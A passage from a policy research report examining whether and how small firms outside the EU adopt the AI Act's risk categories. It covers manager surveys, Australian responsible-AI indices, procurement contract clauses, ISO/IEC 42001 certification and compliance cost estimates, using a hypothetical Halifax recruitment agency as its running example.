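The Foundation and UNESCO take these gaps as a sign of the difficulties that small and medium-sized businesses face. That is plausible, since a firm of 22 people has less money and expertise than even the smallest company in the sample. But the table can't be used to estimate how many such firms have an AI strategy, because the owner of a small agency may have a clear rule about its CV tool and no reason to publish it. Extending the trend to smaller firms would suggest that hardly any have a strategy, which could be an underestimate.

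Among companies with a person or team for AI governance, the most common choice was the data protection officer, though only 11% named one. Smaller firms have a similar option. Canadian privacy law already requires businesses to make somebody responsible for personal information, so the Halifax agency could make that person responsible for the CV tool as well. The agency would not appear in these datasets, because it has no shareholders to report to and files no public annual report.

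## Surveys and experiments with managers and small firms

Researchers could learn how the Halifax agency treats its CV tool only by asking the agency. They do not appear to have asked small deployers outside the EU that have no European business whether they sort their AI tools by the Act's categories. A trade association may have asked its members without publishing the answers. The share of small firms that use the categories is unknown, and the lack of a study is not evidence that it is zero.

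### Two studies that come close

Okoro and Radeljić looked at how ready organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt are for the Act. They concentrated on banks, fintechs, technology companies and other regulated organisations, which are more likely than a small recruiter to employ compliance staff. They concluded that even in these organisations, existing controls do not automatically establish whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, or whether a system is high-risk. They advise organisations outside the EU to work out their exposure before a regulator, customer or contract requires it, but this advice does not show how many do so.

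The other study, *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), is about the environmental impact of AI, but its interviewers also asked about the AI Act. Of the 11 people interviewed, ten either did not know the Act or had taken no specific steps to comply with it. The eleventh, a company co-founder, kept it in mind because it restricts where AI can be used. One of the ten associated the Act mainly with its risk categories, so knowing about the categories does not necessarily lead a person to act on them. The count of ten combines people who had never heard of the Act with people who knew about it and were waiting. Eleven interviews are also far too few to estimate a rate for any kind of firm.

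### An experiment with American managers in 2019

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested how managers respond to news of possible AI regulation. They ran the experiment in August 2019, before the Commission proposed the AI Act and more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so it is best treated as evidence about managers at that time.

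The researchers received 2,610 responses through SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, and kept those of 1,245 managers in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport. They dropped every response from a business with fewer than 50 staff, about a third of the total, so they would have excluded the Halifax agency.

Every manager first read a paragraph about the growth of AI. A control group then read about bias, safety and similar concerns, with no mention of law. Each of the other managers read one of four texts, chosen at random, about:

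- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed US law that would have made firms disclose how their AI systems worked and what effects they had;
- the approach of their own industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care;
- existing law, including a firm's liability if it uses AI to hire or dismiss people;
- California's privacy law, which was about to take effect.

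The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the following year, and the average was 3.4. Reading about the proposed general law lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%. The reminder of existing law had a slightly larger effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. The text about the industry's own regulator had no clear effect.

All four texts led managers to attach more importance to safety. The reminder of existing law and the privacy text also raised concern about privacy, while the text on industry regulators raised concern about bias and transparency. Testing four texts on five ethical issues gave 20 comparisons, about one of which would look significant by chance, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single result.

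The managers also divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending. Those who read about the general law gave about 3 percentage points more to AI strategy, which received 15% on average across the sample. In general, managers who gave more to strategy took the money mainly from staff training and buying AI packages. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think". Taking money from training is less encouraging for a deployer under the AI Act, because Article 26 requires a competent person to oversee the system, and firms usually have to train one. In the experiment, though, "training" meant learning to code and use AI, which is not quite the same as learning to oversee it.

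The fall in planned AI use came mainly from small firms, defined as those with revenue under $10 million, though they still had at least 50 staff. Small firms that read about the general law also shifted money from training to strategy. Yet most of the small firms would probably have been exempt from the proposed law, which would have covered only firms with revenue of at least $50 million or with personal information on more than a million consumers.

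This is the experiment's most useful result for firms outside the EU because it suggests that a manager without a lawyer may react to a law that would not apply to the firm. But the managers reacted by planning to use less AI, and nobody asked them whether they would classify the AI they kept. For example, if an owner in Halifax cancels a CV tool after reading about the AI Act, the Act has influenced the owner, but the firm no longer has a high-risk tool to classify.

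If a reminder of existing law makes managers at least as cautious as news of a bill does, a Canadian owner's caution may stem more from human rights law than from AIDA or the EU.

These figures are from the 2019 working paper. The journal version, by the same four researchers, is *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, they report that the trade-off between ethical concern and planned AI use was stronger in smaller firms. They also acknowledge that the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour.

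Later experiments have not filled the gap. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025) describes a survey of managers in Danish firms, some of whom received information about AI's economic consequences and regulation. The survey covers which policies managers support. Firms that saw risks in AI were more likely to favour regulating it. Denmark is in the EU, so the AI Act binds these firms anyway.

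### Australian surveys of firms that use AI

Australia is a better comparison for Canada because it has no general AI law either, and its government pays for regular surveys of business. The market research firm Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people who help decide their organisation's AI strategy for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). The organisations were all already using or introducing AI and had at least 20 staff, a minimum that the Halifax agency, with 22, would just have met. Fewer than 250 staff worked at 194 of them. The Australian industry department sponsored the work through its National AI Centre.

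One question asked which AI standards or guidelines the organisation had in place, and respondents could choose several.

| Standard or guideline | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Australia's AI Ethics Principles | 46% |
| The organisation's own standards or guidelines | 43% |
| The ISO standard for AI management systems | 36% |
| Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard | 33% |
| NIST AI RMF | 17% |
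| EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | 11% |
| None | 6% |

The EU guidelines in the table are a voluntary text from 2019, separate from the AI Act. They set out general requirements, such as human oversight and transparency, but do not list high-risk uses, so an organisation could follow them closely without ever sorting its tools by risk.

The 11% is about 46 organisations, and some of them probably do business in Europe. Fifth Quadrant doesn't break this figure down by size, but the share among small firms is probably below 11%. Of the organisations with the highest scores for responsible AI, 30% named the EU guidelines, compared with 7% of the much larger "developing" group, and nearly half of the high scorers had at least 1,000 staff.

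Respondents also seem to have interpreted "in place" loosely. In the lowest-scoring group, 81% said they had at least one standard or guideline, yet these organisations had carried out an average of only four or five of the survey's 45 responsible AI practices. Some of them may have counted standards they had obtained but not applied.

The practices themselves are more informative, and several resemble what Article 26 would ask of a deployer.

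| Practice already in place | Share of organisations | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A way for people to intervene in AI decisions | 37% | Human oversight |
| Ongoing monitoring and testing | 33% | Monitoring the system |
| Structured records of AI use | 32% | Keeping logs |
| Telling users about AI systems or AI-made content | 38% | Notices to the people affected |
| Required training for developers and deployers | 24% | Competent overseers and AI literacy |

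Organisations with 20 to 99 staff had adopted 13 of the 45 practices on average, compared with 16 among those with at least 1,000. The smaller organisations did no worse on human intervention, at 39%, but there were only 97 of them, so that figure could be off by about ten points either way. Size makes much less difference here than in the disclosures of listed companies, probably because a survey also covers unpublished rules.

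None of this shows EU influence, because Fifth Quadrant had matched its list of practices to Australia's voluntary standard. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the standard's ten guardrails with guidance built around six practices, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*.

Of the 259 organisations using generative AI, 48% said they had policies or guidelines for it and had communicated them to staff. Some of these policies may not have been written down, since an owner who had told everyone at a meeting not to paste CVs into a chatbot could reasonably have said yes.

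Fifth Quadrant also runs the SME AI Pulse for the National AI Centre. Unlike the Index, it includes firms with fewer than 20 staff and firms that don't use AI. Each month it surveys at least 400 owners and decision-makers in small and medium-sized businesses and weights the results to match the national mix of businesses. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of these businesses were using AI between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of the businesses using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers, which is roughly a fifth of all small and medium-sized businesses. Far fewer told customers about AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns.

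Businesses that used AI or planned to mostly wanted it for writing content and analysing data (54% each). AI-assisted human resources work remained "largely untapped". Writing and data analysis would usually fall under "everything else" in the EU's scheme. Firms whose software ranks applicants or scores borrowers are more relevant, but a survey of all small firms will contain few of them.

Even estimates of the share of firms using AI depend on who answers the survey. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, conducted by researchers at three central banks and Macquarie University between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey put the share of businesses using AI at 78% in the United States and 59% in Australia, where the Pulse found 43% over much the same months. None of these surveys covers Canada, and applying the Australian percentages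 to Nova Scotia would be guesswork.

### Why it matters to have a compliance team

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Most of the studies used interviews, and only two used controlled experiments.

Across the studies, employees who wanted more time or money for responsible AI often cited regulation, including laws that did not yet apply, such as the EU AI Act. This let them present what could look like one employee's ethical preference as a risk to the whole company. Deng and colleagues found that this worked particularly well in organisations with established legal and compliance functions, where regulatory risk already gets attention and money.

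This is direct evidence for anticipatory adoption, but it comes from companies quite unlike the Halifax agency. At a large bank, an analyst worried about a hiring tool can take the AI Act to the legal department, which has lawyers to work out whether it might apply and a budget for acting on the answer. At the agency, a worried recruiter can only go to the owner, who may have chosen the tool. Nobody there has the job of following the Act or reminding the owner about it later.

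Start-ups got less internal support than large technology companies, according to the review. In one study it covers, people in small businesses and start-ups agreed that checking for bias was important, but the pressure to survive left them little time for it. These were mostly firms that build AI. Small deployers probably have even less time for such checks, because AI is not their main business.

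Small firms are also run differently from large ones. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, point out that their governance tends to be informal, that the owner-manager dominates decisions about technology, and that they depend heavily on vendors and consultants. The paper is conceptual and has no survey data, but it suggests why being small could either speed up or slow down adoption of the AI Act's categories. An owner who takes the categories seriously can apply them within days without persuading a committee, while one who doesn't can block them for years, and the firm may then hear of them again only from a vendor or an adviser.

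Compliance staff do not guarantee good practice either. The review describes studies in finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. A small firm without compliance staff may adopt less on paper, but the difference in what happens to applicants could be smaller than the difference in paperwork.

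The review also found that local rules shape what people know. Practitioners in EU countries often traced their awareness to the GDPR, while Australians mentioned their own government's ethics principles. This fits the Australian survey, where the national principles were about four times as popular as the EU guidelines. Small Canadian firms may likewise learn about AI risk mainly from Canadian material, even if its writers borrowed from Europe.

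### Problems with asking

Stated intentions may not predict what a firm does, because a manager can tell a researcher that safety has become more important without then paying anyone to oversee AI. Descriptions of current practice can also be too optimistic. In the Australian Index, 58% of respondents gave their organisation a high rating for human control of AI, but only 37% had a way for people to intervene in AI decisions, and 23% had oversight measures designed for systems that learn or act autonomously.

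Self-selection is harder to detect. Nearly 250 organisations chose to complete an online version of the Index. They averaged 44 out of 100, against 43 in the main survey, which Fifth Quadrant takes as a sign that the score fairly represents the country. But the self-selected group's scores were more spread out, with 31% in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the main survey. The volunteers seem to have included more organisations that were proud of their work and more that were worried about it. A survey about the AI Act would probably attract both kinds too, and miss owners who had never thought about the subject.

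Those owners may also misunderstand the question. Fifth Quadrant's own list of ten "high risk" uses of AI includes recruitment but also recommending products to customers. The AI Act does not treat an ordinary online shop's product recommendations as high-risk. An owner who says the firm has identified its high-risk AI could have either list in mind, or neither.

When real adopters are rare, such misunderstandings can account for most of the reported adoption. If 2% of small firms sorted their tools by the Act's categories, and one in ten of the others wrongly said they did, about 12% of firms would answer yes, but only about one in six of those answers would be true.

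A general survey may also be too small to find any adopters. Among 400 Australian owners, about 170 would be using AI. If one in ten of those had a high-risk use, that would be 17 firms. If one in twenty of these firms had classified the tool, the survey would find one or none.

Researchers could start by asking a few hundred recruitment agencies and small lenders outside the EU to list their software and describe what each tool does. The researchers, rather than the firms, could then classify the tools. Next, they could ask what each firm does differently with tools that rank or score people, where it got any rules for doing so, and whether it has European clients. They should mention the AI Act only at the end, so that the questions don't suggest the answer.

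## How EU categories reach small firms through contracts, standards and guidance

A small firm can follow the AI Act's categories even if nobody there has read the Act, because a customer wrote them into a contract or a vendor built them into its software. Researchers can't easily count such cases because most business contracts are private. But some of the templates for these contracts are public, and they set out in detail what a supplier has to do.

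### A customer's contract

The fullest public example is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. It is a working document that no public body has to use, but a supplier that signs a contract containing the clauses must follow them.

Before delivery, the supplier must set up a risk management system, test the AI against measures chosen in advance, and hand over technical documentation and instructions for use. It must also design the AI so that a person can override or stop it. After delivery, the buyer can audit the supplier once a calendar year or after a substantial modification, and the supplier must make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing them, and a supplier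 that misses it is in default.

The buyer pays the auditor. It normally also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's own audit costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier has failed to meet its obligations. The supplier gets nothing extra for the rest of the work unless the parties agree otherwise.

These terms suit the company that made the Halifax agency's CV tool. Suppose a public hospital in Dublin copied them into its agreement with the agency, which supplies a shortlist, not an AI system. The agency would be promising to document training data it has never seen and to test software it can't change. It should ask the hospital for terms that fit a deployer, such as naming an overseer, keeping the logs it controls and notifying applicants. If the hospital refused, the agency would need the same promises from the tool's maker, or it could rank the hospital's applicants without the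 tool.

The contract can also require more than the Act does. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while these clauses require a supplier to keep any logs it controls for as long as the agreement lasts. The buyer can also apply the clauses to software that doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

The buyer also classifies the system. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers one version of the clauses for high-risk AI and a light version for everything else, so the buyer has usually chosen the category before the supplier sees a draft. A small supplier could therefore apply the controls for a high-risk system without ever classifying its own software.

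The version of the EU model clauses a buyer chooses makes a large difference to the supplier. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticised an earlier light version because it had no default terms on quality management, corrective action or audit. By contrast, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in its practical guide, *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, that even the light version may be overkill in many cases. For a firm of 22 people, overkill is probably the more pressing worry.

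Public buyers could use contract terms like these before the Act became law. The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) took most of their requirements from the proposed Act and built on terms the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithms. So a supplier could have owed its customer something close to the high-risk duties in 2023, four years before those duties apply under the Act.

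A Canadian vendor that sells AI to an Irish hospital is probably already a provider under the Act, so the EU's model clauses for AI procurement would be better evidence of influence beyond the Act's reach if buyers outside the EU borrowed them. American lawyers have at least started to circulate the clauses. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* explains them and discusses private-sector uses. The law firm Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* recommends them as "a practical tool to help any private organisation" meet its legal obligations. A lawyer in Halifax who needed an AI clause could easily start from the same text.

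Many small firms would receive a questionnaire before a contract. Okoro and Radeljić expect EU customers to ask for evidence about data quality, testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and performance. They advise those customers not to demand "full AI Act compliance" from every supplier, and to separate what the law requires from what they would like. Whether a firm has to use the Act's categories would depend on how the questions are worded. The agency would have to classify its CV tool to answer "Do you use high-risk AI?", but it could forward a vendor's test report without knowing that the categories exist.

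### Software vendors and parent companies

In one of Okoro and Radeljić's scenarios, an African bank buys an AI system from a European vendor. Even if nobody uses the system's output in the EU, the bank may receive AI Act documents, restrictions on use and monitoring requirements from the vendor. Okoro and Radeljić advise the bank not to rely only on the vendor's risk classification, because a different use could change it. If the vendor won't provide enough information, the bank should record the gap and then seek a remedy under the contract, restrict its use of the system or formally accept the risk.

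The Halifax agency would be in a similar position if it bought a German CV tool. The fact sheet might label the tool "high-risk", and the instructions might call for a trained overseer. If the licence made those instructions binding, the agency would have to follow them or risk losing the software. A busy recruiter might never read them if they were only advice.

Some vendors reassure customers with documents that don't use the EU's categories. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four AI services, including Bedrock, on which other companies build their own products. Its first follow-up audit, a year later, produced no findings. Genesys, a customer-service software company, lists the standard's territorial relevance as "Global" on its page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. A small customer can infer from such a certificate that an outside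 auditor has examined how the vendor manages AI, but must still work out whether its own use of the software is high-risk.

A multinational can impose categories on its subsidiaries more directly. In another of Okoro and Radeljić's scenarios, a group buys one AI system for its European and African offices and tells a subsidiary to use it, without giving the subsidiary the technical file, the vendor's contract or the history of changes. The local staff would then have no way to check the label head office had given the system. IQ-EQ (2025), an investor services group, links its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the safe adoption of AI "across our global operations", so a decision by one central team can affect many offices. A subsidiary like this may have fewer than 250 staff, but unlike the independent agency in Halifax, it can call the group's lawyers.

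### Insurers, investors and advisers

An insurer could ask about AI on the application form for professional liability cover and charge more if it disliked the answers. There is little public evidence that insurers ask small firms about the AI Act's categories. Etemad (2026) says in *SCITUS*, a proposed framework for Canadian organisations, that some insurers give discounts for strong AI governance, but names no insurer and cites no source. An insurer in Nova Scotia would also have more reason to ask about discrimination complaints than about Annex III, because those complaints could lead to claims under Canadian law.

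Investors have even less influence on an agency owned by its founder, so outside advisers are a likelier route for EU categories. KPMG Canada (2026) announced that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification and could share what it had learned with clients. A small recruiter is unlikely to hire KPMG, but it might use a free checklist from a consultancy or a policy its local lawyer adapted from a larger client's. The owner would probably not know which parts came from the EU, an international standard or the adviser's own habits.

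### A readiness framework, with an old date in it

Okoro and Radeljić wrote their October 2026 study partly as guidance for organisations outside the EU. They analysed the Act and public documents, then applied the same business scenarios to South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. The scenarios cover a bank, a multinational, a fintech that sells credit scores to an EU client, and a company that supplies data, testing or components for someone else's AI.

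The scenarios show that the routes are plausible, but not how often anyone uses them, because Okoro and Radeljić did no interviews and had no access to confidential contracts or internal compliance records. They also acknowledge that public evidence may over-represent larger organisations.

Their four forms of exposure help separate demands that a small firm might otherwise lump together. If the agency agrees to a Dublin client's audit clause, it has contractual exposure. If it must complete an AI questionnaire before the client will consider it, it has market-access exposure, even though it has promised nothing yet. Direct legal exposure depends on the Act itself, whatever the contract says. Supervisory or reputational exposure mainly concerns firms such as banks, whose regulators may ask about their AI even when it is unclear whether the Act applies.

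The framework has seven steps, which the Halifax agency could apply like this:

| Step | What the agency would do |
|---|---|
| Map EU exposure | List its EU clients, the places where people use its rankings, and any contracts that mention the Act |
| Make an AI inventory | Record the CV tool, the interview scheduler and any chatbots, with their purposes and data |
| Classify roles and risk | Note that it is a deployer and that the CV tool is potentially high-risk |
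| Establish governance | Decide who approves changes and who can stop using the tool |
| Strengthen contracts | Ask the vendor for known limitations and notice of changes to the model |
| Keep evidence | File the instructions, training records and reasons for each classification |
| Monitor and review | Repeat the check when the vendor changes the model or a new EU client arrives |

In the third step, Okoro and Radeljić use seven preliminary labels that don't exactly match the Act's scheme, including "lower-risk but contractually significant" and "uncertain". Those two are sensible additions for a firm that answers to clients and has no lawyer. However, they recommend that start-ups at minimum identify EU connections, keep a basic inventory, document each system's intended use and review the vendor's terms. A very small firm could do all of that without sorting anything by risk.

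The study also wrongly lists high-risk requirements among those that applied from 2 August 2026, although the EU had already postponed them, and it describes the AI literacy duty in its older, stronger form. An owner who relied on the study in October might think that the agency was already breaking the high-risk rules on its Dublin assignment, and pay for urgent legal advice it didn't need.

Specialists made this mistake more than two months after the amendment was published. A trade association that copied the text into a template could spread the mistake much further, and members who downloaded the template in 2028 would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Researchers can use such errors as signs of copying.

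### NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

A firm outside the EU that wants rules for its AI can choose a voluntary template. The two best known are the NIST AI RMF, which a US government institute released in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published that December.

| Template | How a firm identifies risky AI | What it can show a customer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It looks for the use in the Act's lists | Its own records |
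| NIST AI RMF | It judges the risk itself | Its own records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | It judges the risk itself, in a documented assessment | An auditor's certificate, if it pays for one |

The NIST framework divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For its CV tool, the Halifax agency would first make someone responsible (Govern) and write down what the tool is for and whom a bad ranking could harm (Map). It would then test the rankings, perhaps by checking whether older applicants rank lower than younger ones with similar experience (Measure), and decide whether to change how it uses the tool or drop it (Manage). This would probably help applicants more than labelling the tool would. But an owner who only wants to know whether the tool counts as high-risk can find out faster from the EU's list.

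ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation more than the individual tool. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives and describes a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. The firm must assess its risks and, when a system could seriously affect people, the effects on them. Certification is optional. A certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly audits to check that the management system still works.

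A certificate doesn't prove that a firm complies with the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the standard is not "harmonised", which means that following it doesn't give a firm a legal presumption that it meets the corresponding requirements. European standards bodies are still drafting harmonised standards for the Act. A certified vendor will already have done much of the work needed to comply, but a Dublin client could reasonably ask for more than the certificate.

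### Many users, few certificates

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that 36% of surveyed organisations named the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025, and 33% named the NIST framework, which is also voluntary. The GDPR was still ahead at 60%, down from 65% a year earlier. According to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, the share that reported no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%. Some of these influences may be slight, though, and the overall percentages are weak evidence about small firms.

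Certificates are much rarer. *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, announced in October 2026 that the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group had been certified, and put the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400. Aventra had an obvious interest in making the group sound exclusive. But about 150 organisations in the Australian Responsible AI Index alone reported having the ISO standard in place. If Aventra's figure is even roughly right, most of those 150 can't have been certified, and some may only have bought a copy of the standard.

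Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the yearly worldwide count of certificates, lists 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, is still new and is not among the 16 standards in the summary. ISO (2025) published the rules for bodies that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001 only in July of that year.

Small firms' share of the certificates appears to be unknown. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) describes a count of valid certificates and the sites they cover at the end of 2025, but the number of sites a company has does not show how many staff it employs.

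The companies that announce their certificates tend to sell AI or advice about it. Snode, which makes cyber defence software, presents itself as one of the first certified organisations in South Africa (ITWeb, *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance*, 2026). Dynascale, which sells AI and workforce software, is believed to be the first on the Isle of Man, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Aventra advertises that its certificate saves customers months of vendor checks. These are good commercial reasons for a vendor to pay an auditor, but a recruitment agency would have little use for a certificate unless a client asked to see one.

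Clients sometimes ask small firms to follow standards in areas other than AI. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises 861 responses, mostly from small and medium-sized firms and European organisations. Quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, while regulatory compliance and supplier requirements helped to justify their everyday use. The survey wasn't about AI, so it supports only by analogy the idea that the AI Act's categories reach small firms through contracts.

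### SCITUS, a Canadian alternative

Etemad published version 2.0 of SCITUS in July 2026. It combines the four NIST functions with Canadian federal and provincial rules, and it has 57 controls, up from 31 a year earlier. It sorts systems by the Canadian government's impact levels, which run from I (low) to IV (very high). Federal institutions must answer a questionnaire to determine a system's level before they use it, but private firms don't have to. A recruiter that followed SCITUS would therefore be voluntarily applying the Canadian government's risk levels rather than the EU's.

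The two schemes can label the same tool differently. Etemad describes the hiring software in his Quebec example as having "moderate individual impact", whereas the AI Act treats software that ranks applicants as high-risk. The employer in his example still tells applicants about the software, explains its main factors on request, offers a human-only review and checks for bias every quarter. Much of this comes from Quebec's Law 25.

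Etemad, the consultant who proposed SCITUS, has a commercial interest in it because he works for Scitus Solutions. His three main examples, set in a federal department, a hospital and a private employer, are hypothetical. He acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework with results from real organisations. There appears to be no count of the firms that use it.

He also warns that small firms may struggle with the full framework and proposes a simpler version, yet he presents the Quebec example as evidence that SCITUS suits them. Some of the SCITUS recommendations are meant for larger organisations, such as a governance committee drawn from several departments and a chief AI officer or equivalent. In Halifax, the owner would probably have to fill all of these roles.

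Local guidance can contain mistakes too. Etemad gives the correct, postponed date for the EU's high-risk duties, but one of his tables lists Alberta's 2025 privacy laws as covering all sectors, although his text describes them as a new public-sector regime. A private recruitment firm in Calgary that read only the table could prepare for rules that don't apply to it. The framework had six releases in thirteen months, which should help Etemad correct such errors, but users will benefit only if they notice the new versions.

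### Whether adoption by contract is voluntary

The agency is legally free to turn down the Dublin client, negotiate the audit clause or use a recruiter instead of the CV tool. If it breaks a contract, it may lose the client or owe damages, but the clause alone does not expose it to a regulator's fine. Okoro and Radeljić similarly advise suppliers to assess and negotiate such demands rather than accept them as a full statement of their legal obligations. On this view, adopting the categories by contract is voluntary in the same way as agreeing to a deadline or a price.

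The opposite answer is based on bargaining power. If a Toronto bank provides 40% of the agency's revenue and won't change its standard terms, the owner can't refuse them without putting jobs at risk. DiMaggio and Powell described this kind of coercive pressure.

The second answer seems to better fit a small firm with one dominant client, while the first fits a firm that can easily replace the work. The client's reason for the demand also matters. A Dublin employer may write Article 26 into its contract because the Act will bind it from December 2027, and the agency is then helping the employer obey the law. If a bank with no European business used the same words, the bank would be the voluntary adopter and the agency would only be following its customer's terms.

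## What adoption costs a small firm

Adopting the AI Act's categories mostly takes staff time. Someone has to read the rules, list the firm's AI tools, write a policy and train colleagues. Annex III takes about as long to read in a firm of 22 people as in one of 2,200, so the smaller firm spends far more time per employee.

No one appears to have published an estimate of what Article 26 costs a small deployer. The best-known figures are for companies that build AI, and the main dispute about them began when a critic applied them to firms that only use it.

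### The 2021 estimate for providers

Before it proposed the Act, the European Commission paid for a cost study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The study used the Standard Cost Model, which splits each legal requirement into tasks, estimates how many minutes each task takes, and multiplies the time by an hourly wage, here €32. It then adds the cost of purchases and extra staff. The study applied this method to an imaginary AI system that cost €170,000 to develop.

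| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total to be about 36% lower by 2025, or roughly €18,700, because companies already do some of this work and get faster with practice. Their estimate leaves out fees for outside lawyers, whom a small firm is more likely to need. Most of the experts at one of their workshops also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

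A provider also needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. A company without one would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set it up and get one product assessed, then €71,400 a year, mostly for a full-time employee to run it. These figures came largely from one expert on medical software at Philips, who had described a company of 100 people. Six of 11 workshop respondents considered them the most realistic. They are probably too high for the maker of a CV tool, because the final Act normally lets such a company assess its own product instead of paying an outside body.

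To estimate the cost for smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs were fixed and that the other half rose with the number of staff. They treated the yearly running costs as entirely fixed. Their formula gives these first-year costs for a provider starting without a quality management system:

| Staff | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | €189,000–272,000 | €8,600–12,400 |
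| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The provider with 22 staff pays about three times as much per employee as the one with 100. But this assumes that half the cost is fixed, so the table illustrates the disadvantage of being small without establishing how large it is.

The Halifax agency buys a finished product, so its vendor would pay these costs and try to recover them through the price. A vendor with 500 customers could cover the €29,277 and the €71,400 by charging each about €200 a year, while one with 20 customers would need about €5,000 from each. A small buyer that wants a compliant tool therefore has a reason to choose a big vendor.

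### The dispute over €400,000

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) used the Commission's figures to argue that the Act would be very expensive. The Center is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank funded partly by large technology companies. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a paper on the Commission's analysis, calls it "a high-profile US lobbyist". Mueller's press release for the Center, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a typical small or mid-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

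CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), though it too had an interest, since it was defending its own work. CEPS said the Center had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The study had assumed that these were 10% of the total, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The 17% also applies only to companies that don't already do any of the required work.

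CEPS was right about the €31 billion figure but less fair about the €400,000 figure, which it thought the Center had reached by adding €71,400 to €330,000. The study gives €401,450 as the top of the range for a provider with 100 staff in its first year. The Center's mistake was to apply that cost to a firm that deploys AI, since only providers need a quality management system.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller defended counting the cost of a quality management system, while Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have one. Renda and colleagues thought smaller companies were less likely to have one, so Mueller's argument has some force for a small vendor, though none for a recruitment agency.

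### What the GDPR did to profits

Estimates made before a law applies can be badly wrong, so it helps to check what happened to companies' accounts after the GDPR. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies in industries that sold a large share of their output to the EU with those in industries that sold less there, before and after 2018. In the later journal version, which has the same title, Frey and Presidente (2024) dropped EU companies from the main sample, counted only sales to consumers and found smaller effects.

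| Effect on exposed companies | 2022 working paper | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, all sectors | Down 8% | No clear effect |
| Sales, all sectors | Down 2% | No clear effect |
| Profits, technology companies | Small ones: down by almost twice the average. Large ones: no clear effect | Down 2.1% |

The later figures are the better guide to companies outside the EU. The evidence on size is weak in both versions, because the database over-represents large, productive companies and the sample contains only companies with patents. Small companies' profits fell by about two percentage points more than large ones' when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees, but there was no difference when they measured it by sales. They also put EU companies back into the sample for this comparison, and they advise caution about the results.

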